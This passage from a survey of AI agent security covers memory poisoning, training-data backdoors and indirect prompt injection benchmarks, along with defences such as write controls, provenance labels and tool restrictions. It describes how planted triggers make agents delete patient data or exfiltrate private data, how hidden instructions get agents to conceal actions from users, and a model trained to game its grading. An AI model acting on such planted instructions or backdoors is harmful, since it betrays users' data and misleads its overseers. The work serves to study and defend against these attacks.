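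The attacker could add a few records to the store and had access to the retriever's encoder, although the attack also worked reasonably well on other encoders. Each planted record paired a harmful action with a trigger, a short phrase chosen so that any request containing it would retrieve the planted records. The harmful actions included a sudden stop by the driving agent and the deletion of patient data by the health agent. On requests without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by only 0.74% on average. Like a backdoor in a model's weights, AgentPoison relies on a trigger, but it leaves the model itself unchanged.

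The abstract gives an average success rate above 80% with fewer than 0.1% of records poisoned. The detailed results are more modest. On average, in 81.2% of test cases every record that the software retrieved was a planted one. Once that had happened, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The researchers also measured how often the final harm occurred, such as a collision, and this averaged 62.6%. The ranges below cover two language models and two types of retriever:

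| Agent | Planted records | Only planted records retrieved | Attacker's action chosen after retrieval | Final harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 among about 23,000 (0.09%) | 78–84% | 65–95% | 55–60% |
| Question answering | 4 among about 10,000 (0.04%) | 58–67% | 22–74% | 59–73% |
| Health records | 2 among about 700 (0.3%) | 97–100% | 8–98% | 54–69% |

The health agent's poison rate was therefore about three times the advertised limit. Retrieval and action need separate figures because the planted records came up almost every time with either model, but the agent then took the attacker's action in 92% to 98% of cases with GPT-3.5 and only 8% to 22% with Llama 3. The final-harm figures with Llama 3 were 66% to 69%, far above the rate of the attacker's action. Some of that apparent harm was probably ordinary failure, since this version of the agent completed only 33% to 38% of its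 tasks correctly even without an attack.

The planted records would have kept working until someone removed them. Filtering out oddly worded requests or rephrasing them before the search did little, and the attack still ended in harm in 47% to 62% of cases. Chen and colleagues argue that RobustRAG would not help either, since all the retrieved records can be false. Tighter control over who could write to the store would have prevented the attack.

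### Attackers without access to the store

AgentPoison's main weakness as a model of real attacks is that the attacker must both write to the agent's memory and get the trigger into someone else's request. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions worded so that the agent produces faulty reasoning and saves it as an example. When another user later asks about the same subject, the agent retrieves the example and tends to repeat the fault. In one set of tests, the agent looked up the wrong patient's records.

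The attacker got health-records, shopping and question-answering agents, all using GPT-4 or GPT-4o, to produce and save the faulty reasoning in 98.2% of attempts. That reasoning then appeared in an average of 76.8% of the victims' test queries, ranging from 57% for switching patients to 98.9% for switching products with GPT-4o.

These results depend on all users sharing one memory, and in some cases on how full it is. When the researchers increased the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 and kept the number of attack queries the same, the success rate for switching patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% for the other two tasks compared, switching medicines and switching products.

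Torres and colleagues studied an attacker with even less access, an outsider who can only send emails or calendar invitations to a personal assistant. Typically, the attacker writes that a colleague has a new email address, and the assistant later sends mail meant for that colleague to the attacker. The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models. The agents saved the false material in about 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%. The least vulnerable design, ExpeL, stores past action sequences as examples to learn from rather than as facts. The attack changed ExpeL's behaviour 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

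Filters for prompt injection often miss these messages because many contain a false claim or a polite request instead of an order. One filter, which used an OpenAI model, flagged 85% of the messages worded as orders but only 6% of those worded politely. Another, trained to detect injected commands, caught none of either kind. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, and that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit.

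### Following one entry through later tasks

The newest measurements come from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark by researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft. They added malicious instructions to a single tool result, then let an agent continue with a series of ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. Each task started with an empty context, so the instructions could affect it only through memory. The researchers compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. They also tested an attack that another model had refined for each system by trial and error.

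| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the instructions | Later tasks that retrieved them | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected by the refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the five systems saved the instructions almost every time, but the later effects varied greatly. Graphiti often stored the full text but returned only short facts about how people and things are related, and these could omit the instructions. Memory design therefore matters a good deal, even when the model and attack are the same.

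With A-MEM, the refined attack took effect in 19% of the sessions in which the agent first read the instructions, but in 44% of later tasks. A developer who tested only the first session would have underestimated the danger. The instructions also spread to entries that the agent wrote or altered after the original attack. These entries supplied at least some of the malicious text in 40% of the later A-MEM tasks that retrieved any, rising to 63% with the refined attack.

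A long history of ordinary conversations made the attack much less effective, because harmless entries competed with the malicious one for retrieval. The researchers filled the memories with about 50 earlier conversations and then ran mixed series of tasks from all four areas. The attack affected 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM, a smaller share with the others and none with Letta. But a low rate per task can still add up over many tasks, and with Memora the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs.

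These figures are lower than those for AgentPoison and MINJA, but the comparison doesn't show that newer models are safer, because the earlier attacks targeted particular kinds of request. *MemoryDojo* counts effects on a wide range of later tasks, many of which gave the attacker little opportunity.

### Companies that promote themselves through memory

Businesses have already tried to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one of these buttons opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some prompts also included whole passages of advertising copy.

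Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons was marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

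The companies controlled only the text in a link, which a visitor had to click. The text then reached the assistant as the user's own request. This method is harder to stop than an instruction in a web page, because even an assistant that perfectly separated its user's requests from outside data might obey. If the assistant saved the text to its memory, it could influence recommendations until somebody deleted it.

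Microsoft's report is good evidence that companies want to influence assistants this way, but not that they succeed. Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entries, or whether any recommendation or purchase changed. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. Its stories of a business ruined by bad investment advice and of a finance chief misled about cloud suppliers are hypothetical. The number of companies could be much higher than 31, since the review covered only links in the email traffic that Microsoft could observe.

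### Controlling what the agent saves

The most direct remedy for the promotional buttons is to ask the user before saving anything. Few people would knowingly approve an entry that calls an unfamiliar website the best source of financial advice. But the requests would interrupt users often, and busy users may approve entries without reading them. Even a careful user would find it hard to judge a plausible change of email address. Approval also fails when the attacker is the one giving it. The shopping agent in the MINJA tests saved only sessions that its user considered successful, and the attack still worked 77% to 99% of the time.

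Software can make the decision instead. Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, which uses a language model to score each proposed entry before the agent saves it. The strictest version considers who supplied the information, whether it contradicts other entries and whether it could redirect messages or leak data. A second check examines entries when the agent retrieves them. Together, the checks reduced the email attack's average success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored entries less reliably. Ordinary answers got only slightly worse with the one memory design that the researchers discuss in detail. However, they did not test attackers who knew about the defence, and they chose the scoring weights by intuition.

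A simpler warning system can easily become useless by flagging too many honest requests or missing attacks. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag requests that might carry any risk. It caught 123 of 135 attacks on patient records but also flagged 34 of 50 honest requests. When asked a narrower question, it caught 131 of the 135 but none of the 225 attacks on the shopping and question-answering agents. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that checks made when an entry is saved work much less well against entries that do harm only in combination or in a particular later situation.

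Giving each user a separate store would block the basic form of MINJA, because one user's entries could not reach another. The attacker would have to take over the victim's account. However, developers often prefer a shared store because it lets the agent learn from many people's tasks. Separate stores also do not protect against a malicious email sent to the victim's own assistant. When several agents share a store, one agent's false entry can mislead the others, and Chu lists access control for such stores as an open problem.

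### Labels, deletion and expiry

Recording where each entry came from is useful because an entry's wording may not show whether it is malicious. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that an agent's summary of a malicious document is a genuine summary, and nobody can distinguish it from a harmless one without a record of its origin. As with documents in a knowledge base, that record has to be carried through every summary, which requires extra storage and changes to the memory software.

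A label offers weak protection if the model merely reads it. When Kwon added an "unverified" tag to false entries from mem0, the rate of unauthorised approvals fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A direct instruction to distrust the memory made the agent too cautious when it had nothing else to rely on. It then referred every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. Labels will probably work better if ordinary software enforces them, for instance by blocking payment changes based on entries from outside emails.

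Most major assistants let users view their saved memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can also delete individual entries or turn memory off, although the assistant then stops remembering their preferences. Reviewing memories takes little effort, but users have to remember to do it and recognise a false entry when they see one. If the software has rewritten a tentative remark as a dated fact, nothing in the entry shows that it is false. Deleting the original entry may not be enough, since *MemoryDojo* showed that later entries can repeat it. A full repair requires a record of which entries were derived from which.

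Automatic expiry limits the damage from false entries that nobody notices, and it would also remove some legitimate entries that have gone out of date. But it removes useful old facts too, so a company might reasonably let delivery estimates expire after a month but keep a customer's stated allergies indefinitely. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid expiry by acting shortly before the victim uses the agent.

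### Checking memories against each other

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing related memories when the agent retrieves them, to catch entries that look harmless when inspected one at a time. The system works out what reasoning each memory would lead to and discards memories whose reasoning departs from the consensus. It also saves the errors it finds as lessons in a separate store, which the agent checks before acting. Wei and colleagues report that this reduced attack success by more than 95% with little loss of usefulness. According to Chu, it lowers the system's throughput (the work it can complete in a given time) by about 15%.

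The method has the same weakness as voting among retrieved documents. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it works against a few bad entries but fails when an attacker adds enough consistent ones to become the consensus. It also needs several comparable memories. In *MemForm* (2026), which tested an adapted version, the software had to skip the check whenever only one record was available. Torres and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for memories that consist of separate facts, such as a supplier's account number, because these contain no reasoning to compare.

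Kwon's results support checking an independent source when a decision depends on a single fact. When the access agent could consult an official staff directory as well as its poisoned memory, all three models tested made the correct decision every time, without referring legitimate requests to a person. The directory was always right in these tests, so they did not cover cases where both sources are wrong. The purchasing agent can already check the supplier database, so it has no reason to keep account numbers in its memory.

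## Poisoned training data: Tay, the 250-document experiment and agent logs

False documents and false memories are stored outside the model, so an operator who finds one can delete it. Corrupted training data is harder to undo. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model reproduces patterns in the examples. If someone has tampered with the examples, the fault ends up in the weights, and deleting the examples afterwards doesn't remove it.

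Suppose the manufacturer wants a cheaper purchasing agent and trains a small model on the current agent's logs from last year. If an attacker tricked the current agent that year into accepting new bank details without a check, the new model may learn to skip the check too. Correcting the supplier database would not change the new model's behavior.

A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when a trigger appears, so it is probably harder to notice than one that misbehaves constantly. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. The experimenters added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier then put any image with the patch into the category they had chosen.

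### Systems that learned from the public

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and used its conversations there as training data, so attackers needed only Twitter accounts to poison it. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users coordinated to feed Tay racist and offensive language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they wrote. Repeating text on command requires no learning, so the offensive posts produced that way are weak evidence of poisoning. But MITRE also records that Tay began to use such language unprompted with people who had no part in the attack. Microsoft took Tay offline after less than a day.

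Spammers tried something similar on Gmail's filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account from Google's anti-abuse work, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate, hoping to shift the filter's boundary between the two. Vassilev and colleagues date the attacks to about the same time as Tay, but the attempts Bursztein describes came later. They also suggest that the attacks let other malicious emails through, whereas Bursztein calls them attempts and reports no such failure.

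The third case involved VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Someone uploaded altered copies of a common ransomware program. MITRE reports that several security companies then began to classify the copies as that ransomware, although most of the copies would not run.

In all three cases, the attackers acted after the system's release and relied on its developers to keep training it on new data. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings because normal readings drift as a plant ages. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

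### The 250-document experiment

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, from huge collections of text that come largely from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many malicious documents an attacker would need to place in such a collection to poison a model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave larger models proportionally more text, as is common practice.

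The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. These taught a harmless, easily measured backdoor in which the model should write gibberish after a particular phrase and normally otherwise. The team trained 72 models, counting repeat runs and variations in the amount of clean text.

The backdoor did not take hold reliably at any model size with 100 documents, but it worked at all four sizes with 250. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training.

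Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The table shows what that would require, based on the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
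| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If attackers need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger training set gives them more places to plant those documents without adding to their work. Needing a fixed percentage would mean more work as the training set grew, which would make the largest models the safest. The number might stay roughly fixed because larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poison by the additional clean text they see.

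Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it may appear to, because attackers' main obstacle is getting a developer to include any of their documents in the training data, not writing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### What the experiment leaves open

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish can disrupt a service but does little other harm. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect computer code or bypass a model's safety rules. The pretraining results therefore don't show that 250 documents could make a model leak data or approve a fraudulent payment.

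Souly and colleagues tested one harmful behaviour, but only in fine-tuning, a later stage that uses far less data to adapt a model to particular tasks. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

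The largest model in the pretraining tests had 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold for much larger ones. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that developers normally do next. In a separate test, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Later training on clean text may therefore remove some backdoors, but developers cannot rely on it to do so.

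### Agents trained on records of their work

A company that fine-tunes an agent works with a much smaller dataset, and much of it may come from live data. Commonly, a powerful model, the teacher, carries out tasks on websites or with software tools while a program records the teacher's inputs and actions. The company then trains a cheaper model, the student, on these records, called traces.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to corrupt this process. The attacker could supply some of the traces, publish a base model with a backdoor, or tamper with a web page or tool that the teacher would use. In the main tests, the attacker wanted the student to send private user data or details of its task to an outside server whenever the trigger appeared. The tests covered web browsing and customer service, which involves calling software tools.

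| What the attacker corrupted | Attack success rate, customer service | Attack success rate, web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the traces | 97% (100 poisoned traces) | 99% (454 poisoned samples) |
| The base model, which the developer then fine-tuned on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| A tool or web page that the teacher used | 100% (200 poisoned traces) | 92% (1,242 poisoned samples) |

In the customer-service tests, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 raised it to 97%. A small increase in the number of poisoned traces can therefore make a harmless dataset dangerous.

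The attack through a tool or web page is the most relevant to live data, because the attacker doesn't need access to the training set. The attacker hides an instruction where the teacher will read it, the teacher follows it, and the developer's software saves the result as an example of good work. Before fine-tuning, the same hidden instruction worked on the student in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. Training on the corrupted records raised these rates to 100% and 92%, so an instruction that might have misled the teacher in only one session became a lasting weakness in the student.

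Normal performance figures did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned agents leaked the data and still finished their tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent only for completing tasks, raised the completion rate from 35% to 45% but left the attack success rate above 99%. When the researchers instead taught an agent to abandon its task and visit the attacker's website, it completed only 5% of its tasks, which a company would notice much sooner.

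These rates apply only when the trigger is present, and the researchers always supplied it. A real attacker would also have to expose the finished agent to the trigger, but could do so by controlling a tool or website that the agent uses regularly. The agents also had a tool that could send data to an outside address. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and are older than those now on sale. At the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the smallest model and almost every time on the three larger ones.

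### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding many honest records to training data can make a few bad ones more dangerous. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for one included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, requested with other names or no name, the model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a user's message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

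They attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned examples. Each one combines a kind of task with a trigger, so a model trained on these examples alone could link the odd behaviour to either, and it tends to link it to the task. When clean examples of the same task without the trigger are added, the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger.

A more worrying test used training examples of a model gaming its grading, under a system prompt that asked for this. After training on these examples alone, a model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, not far above the 4.3% before training. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate under that prompt to 15.7%, but left it near the original level under an ordinary prompt.

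The language-model experiments fine-tuned two small open-weight models, rather than pretraining them, and used data the researchers had constructed. They do not show that clean data generally makes poisoning worse, and in Souly and colleagues' tests, later training on clean text weakened the backdoor. But the experiments undermine the common procedure of testing a supplier's batch of data in isolation and approving it if nothing bad happens. The company's own clean logs could supply the contrast that activates the batch. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as distinctive templates, before mixing data, but they have not tested this.

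### Controlling what enters training

As with a knowledge base, provenance records let a developer exclude unapproved sources, and digital signatures can show that nobody has altered a file since its approval. But *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that such records do not establish that a component will behave safely. For example, the traces from a tampered web page would pass a check of their origin because they came from the company's own teacher model.

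Holding live data back before training gives people and software time to inspect it. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender examines them. A delay would have given Microsoft a chance to catch the abuse directed at Tay before it affected other users. However, a delay also makes the system adapt more slowly, which matters for a spam filter because spammers constantly change their methods.

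Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because 250 documents would fall under almost any percentage limit on a large dataset. Attackers can get around either kind of limit by using many accounts, which they can buy on criminal forums.

Automatic screening can miss many poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned traces through four safety models designed to flag harmful content. When the attacker had supplied the traces directly, none of the four caught more than 8% of the poisoned ones. One also flagged 52% of the honest customer-service traces, because these normally contain addresses and card details. The best result came with the tampered web pages, where one model caught 69% of the poisoned samples with no false alarms. It still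 missed more than 370, and about 225 had been enough for the attack to start working. Some older methods remove examples that reduce a model's accuracy, but a well-made backdoor example may not reduce it.

### Testing and replacing the model

Bursztein recommends that, before releasing an updated model, developers compare its answers with the previous version's on the same inputs and require it to pass a trusted set of test cases. These checks should catch a spam filter that has begun to accept obvious spam, but will usually miss a backdoor because the test cases are unlikely to contain the trigger.

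Specialised backdoor tests try to reconstruct the trigger or look for signs of it inside the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that most were designed for image classifiers and assume a fixed visual pattern. Boisvert and colleagues tried a newer method that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then checks for unusual activity in the directions that changed most. It detected every attack, but also flagged 97% of legitimate customer-service tasks and 100% of legitimate web tasks. The researchers had calibrated it on data that did not match those tasks closely enough, and a company could easily make the same mistake.

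If someone discovers a backdoor, the quickest remedy is to roll back to a version of the model from before the poisoning. The developer must have kept earlier versions and know when the bad data arrived. Rolling back also discards anything useful the model has learned since, and it fails if the backdoor was already in the base model. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces a fault in a deployed model to the training examples responsible so that the developer can remove them and retrain. Fine-tuning the faulty model on clean data takes less computation than retraining, but in Boisvert and colleagues' tests it left the backdoor almost intact.

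A company can limit the damage from an undetected backdoor by restricting what the agent's tools can do. If the surrounding software lets the purchasing agent send data only to approved suppliers, a trigger cannot make the agent send the price list to a stranger's server. Boisvert and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose an action the software allows, such as emailing confidential material through an approved service, so the software also needs to check what the agent sends.

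## Hidden instructions under test: the Gray Swan competition and laboratory figures

An adversarial input, unlike poisoned data, can do harm without persisting. The outcome depends on how the model treats the text and what the surrounding software lets the model do next.

Some early tests on agents used images. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots has to interpret images, so altered images can mislead it, just as they can mislead image classifiers. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in agents at the ICLR conference in 2025. Recent tests mostly use text instructions, which anyone can write.

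### What a success rate depends on

To test how well the purchasing agent resists hidden instructions, a tester must first choose a scenario, meaning the manager's request, the available tools and the place where the attacker's text appears, such as the body of a supplier's email. The tester must also choose the attacker's goal, because a model that refuses to pay a stranger may still obey an instruction to leave a rival supplier's offer out of its summary.

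The number of attempts matters because a model's output varies from run to run and an attacker can try many wordings. The product's safeguards also matter, such as a filter that scans each email before the model reads it. Testers often switch these safeguards off to study the model alone, even if customers never use it without them.

The tester must also decide whether the attacker can adapt the text after seeing how the agent responds. Fixed attacks are easy to rerun but are a weak guide to how a model will handle new ones. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published filters, including some whose designers had reported an attack success rate of zero. For this reason, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected new attacks through a public competition for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

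### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a security company, ran the competition with several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times.

The agent used tools such as email or shopping systems in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical interface in 8. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The participant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and must get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

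Participants always controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. Real attackers rarely have this information. The agent then had one turn to respond. Nothing carried over to later sessions, although in real use some of the actions would have lasting effects, such as a backdoor in a company's code.

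The attack also had to stay hidden from the user, which AgentDojo and other earlier benchmarks did not require. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because most users see only the agent's final reply, and the full record of its tool calls is usually too long to check. In 32 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an automated judge checked whether the reply concealed the attack. Seven other scenarios tested only the action, and two tested only the reply.

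This condition lowered the success rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate of the 13 models, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5%. Its reply passed in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts.

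Even so, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks on every model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the developer's training seemed to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science test, but 8.5% of attacks on Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8% on Kimi K2.

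A low success rate per attempt mostly reflects how long it takes to find a working attack, and an attack that has worked once is much more dependable. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, and those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One set of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, so an attacker may not need to know which model a company uses.

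### Claude in the browser, with and without safeguards

Anthropic publishes detailed figures in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes a test of agents that browse the web. It uses 129 scenarios, with attacks by professional testers and ten attempts at each. These are the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

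| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios beaten, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios beaten, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode combines two safeguards. One scans the data that tools return and flags text that resembles an injected instruction. The other checks the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. An attack has to get past both, and with them on, almost no attacks succeeded against even the weakest model in the table. The zero for Opus 5 is therefore a result for the model and safeguards together. Without the safeguards, Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5, which ranks below it in Anthropic's range.

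Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/129)), if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet. It is also unclear how far the attackers adapted. Anthropic called the July test adaptive, but in September, describing a version with 110 scenarios, it explained that testers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. Auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5, but an attacker who had practised against auto mode itself might have done better.

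Results for one kind of work may not carry over to another. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding test. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan also keeps a benchmark of attacks from its competitions that work on many models. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

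By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%. The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the rest scored between 24% and 53%. The rise for Opus 5 probably reflects the new attacks rather than any change in the model, so scores on this benchmark should be reported with their dates.

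Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But it refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared.

A much larger change came from improving the attacker. Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from repeated attempts. Anthropic used it in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In September, Anthropic reported results for the existing version and for a stronger one that Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks:

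| Model, with extended thinking | Existing attacker, no scanning | Stronger attacker, no scanning | Stronger attacker, with scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

"Scanning" here means the safeguard that inspects tool results. It helped Opus 5 a great deal, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for the test, an advantage no real attacker would have. Even so, the jump from 2.7% to 90.9% on the same tasks shows that a low rate means little without knowing how strong the attacker was.

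### PromptArmor's benchmark

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers some newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits if models look vulnerable, just as Anthropic benefits if its models look safe.

The company took tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones that its own researchers had discovered. The tasks are long, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and the attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. A selection of the results follows:

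| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

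The percentages match whole numbers out of 210, from 5 successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon to 192 on Grok 4.5. With a sample of that size, chance could easily explain the order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not the gap between either of them and Grok 4.5. The newer models from OpenAI and xAI did far better than their predecessors, so a company can sometimes greatly reduce its exposure just by upgrading.

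### Why the figures don't form one ranking

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 10.0% on PromptArmor's. It would be a mistake to conclude that the newer model is ten times as vulnerable, because the tests measured different things:

| Test | Source of the attacks | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | People adapting to each model | Attempts that succeeded, in most scenarios without the user being able to tell |
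| Gray Swan benchmark | Saved attacks from competitions | Chance of at least one success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
| Anthropic's browser test | Professional testers | Successful attempts, and scenarios beaten within 10 attempts |
| Shade coding test | Automated attacker trained on the test scenarios | Successful attempts, and scenarios beaten within 200 attempts |
| FrontierBreach | Attacks generated by PromptArmor's software | Successful test cases, with the number of attempts (k) given as 5 |

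On Gray Swan's benchmark, the Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models ran through their public services. Those services may include such safeguards, which could make the other models look more resistant to attack than they would without them.

A benchmark built from a competition is also harder on the models that took part, because participants tailored attacks to them. For this reason, Anthropic warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable with the others, and in September it stopped reporting results for models that recent competitions had targeted. Gray Swan also discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed, and Anthropic corrected the figures.

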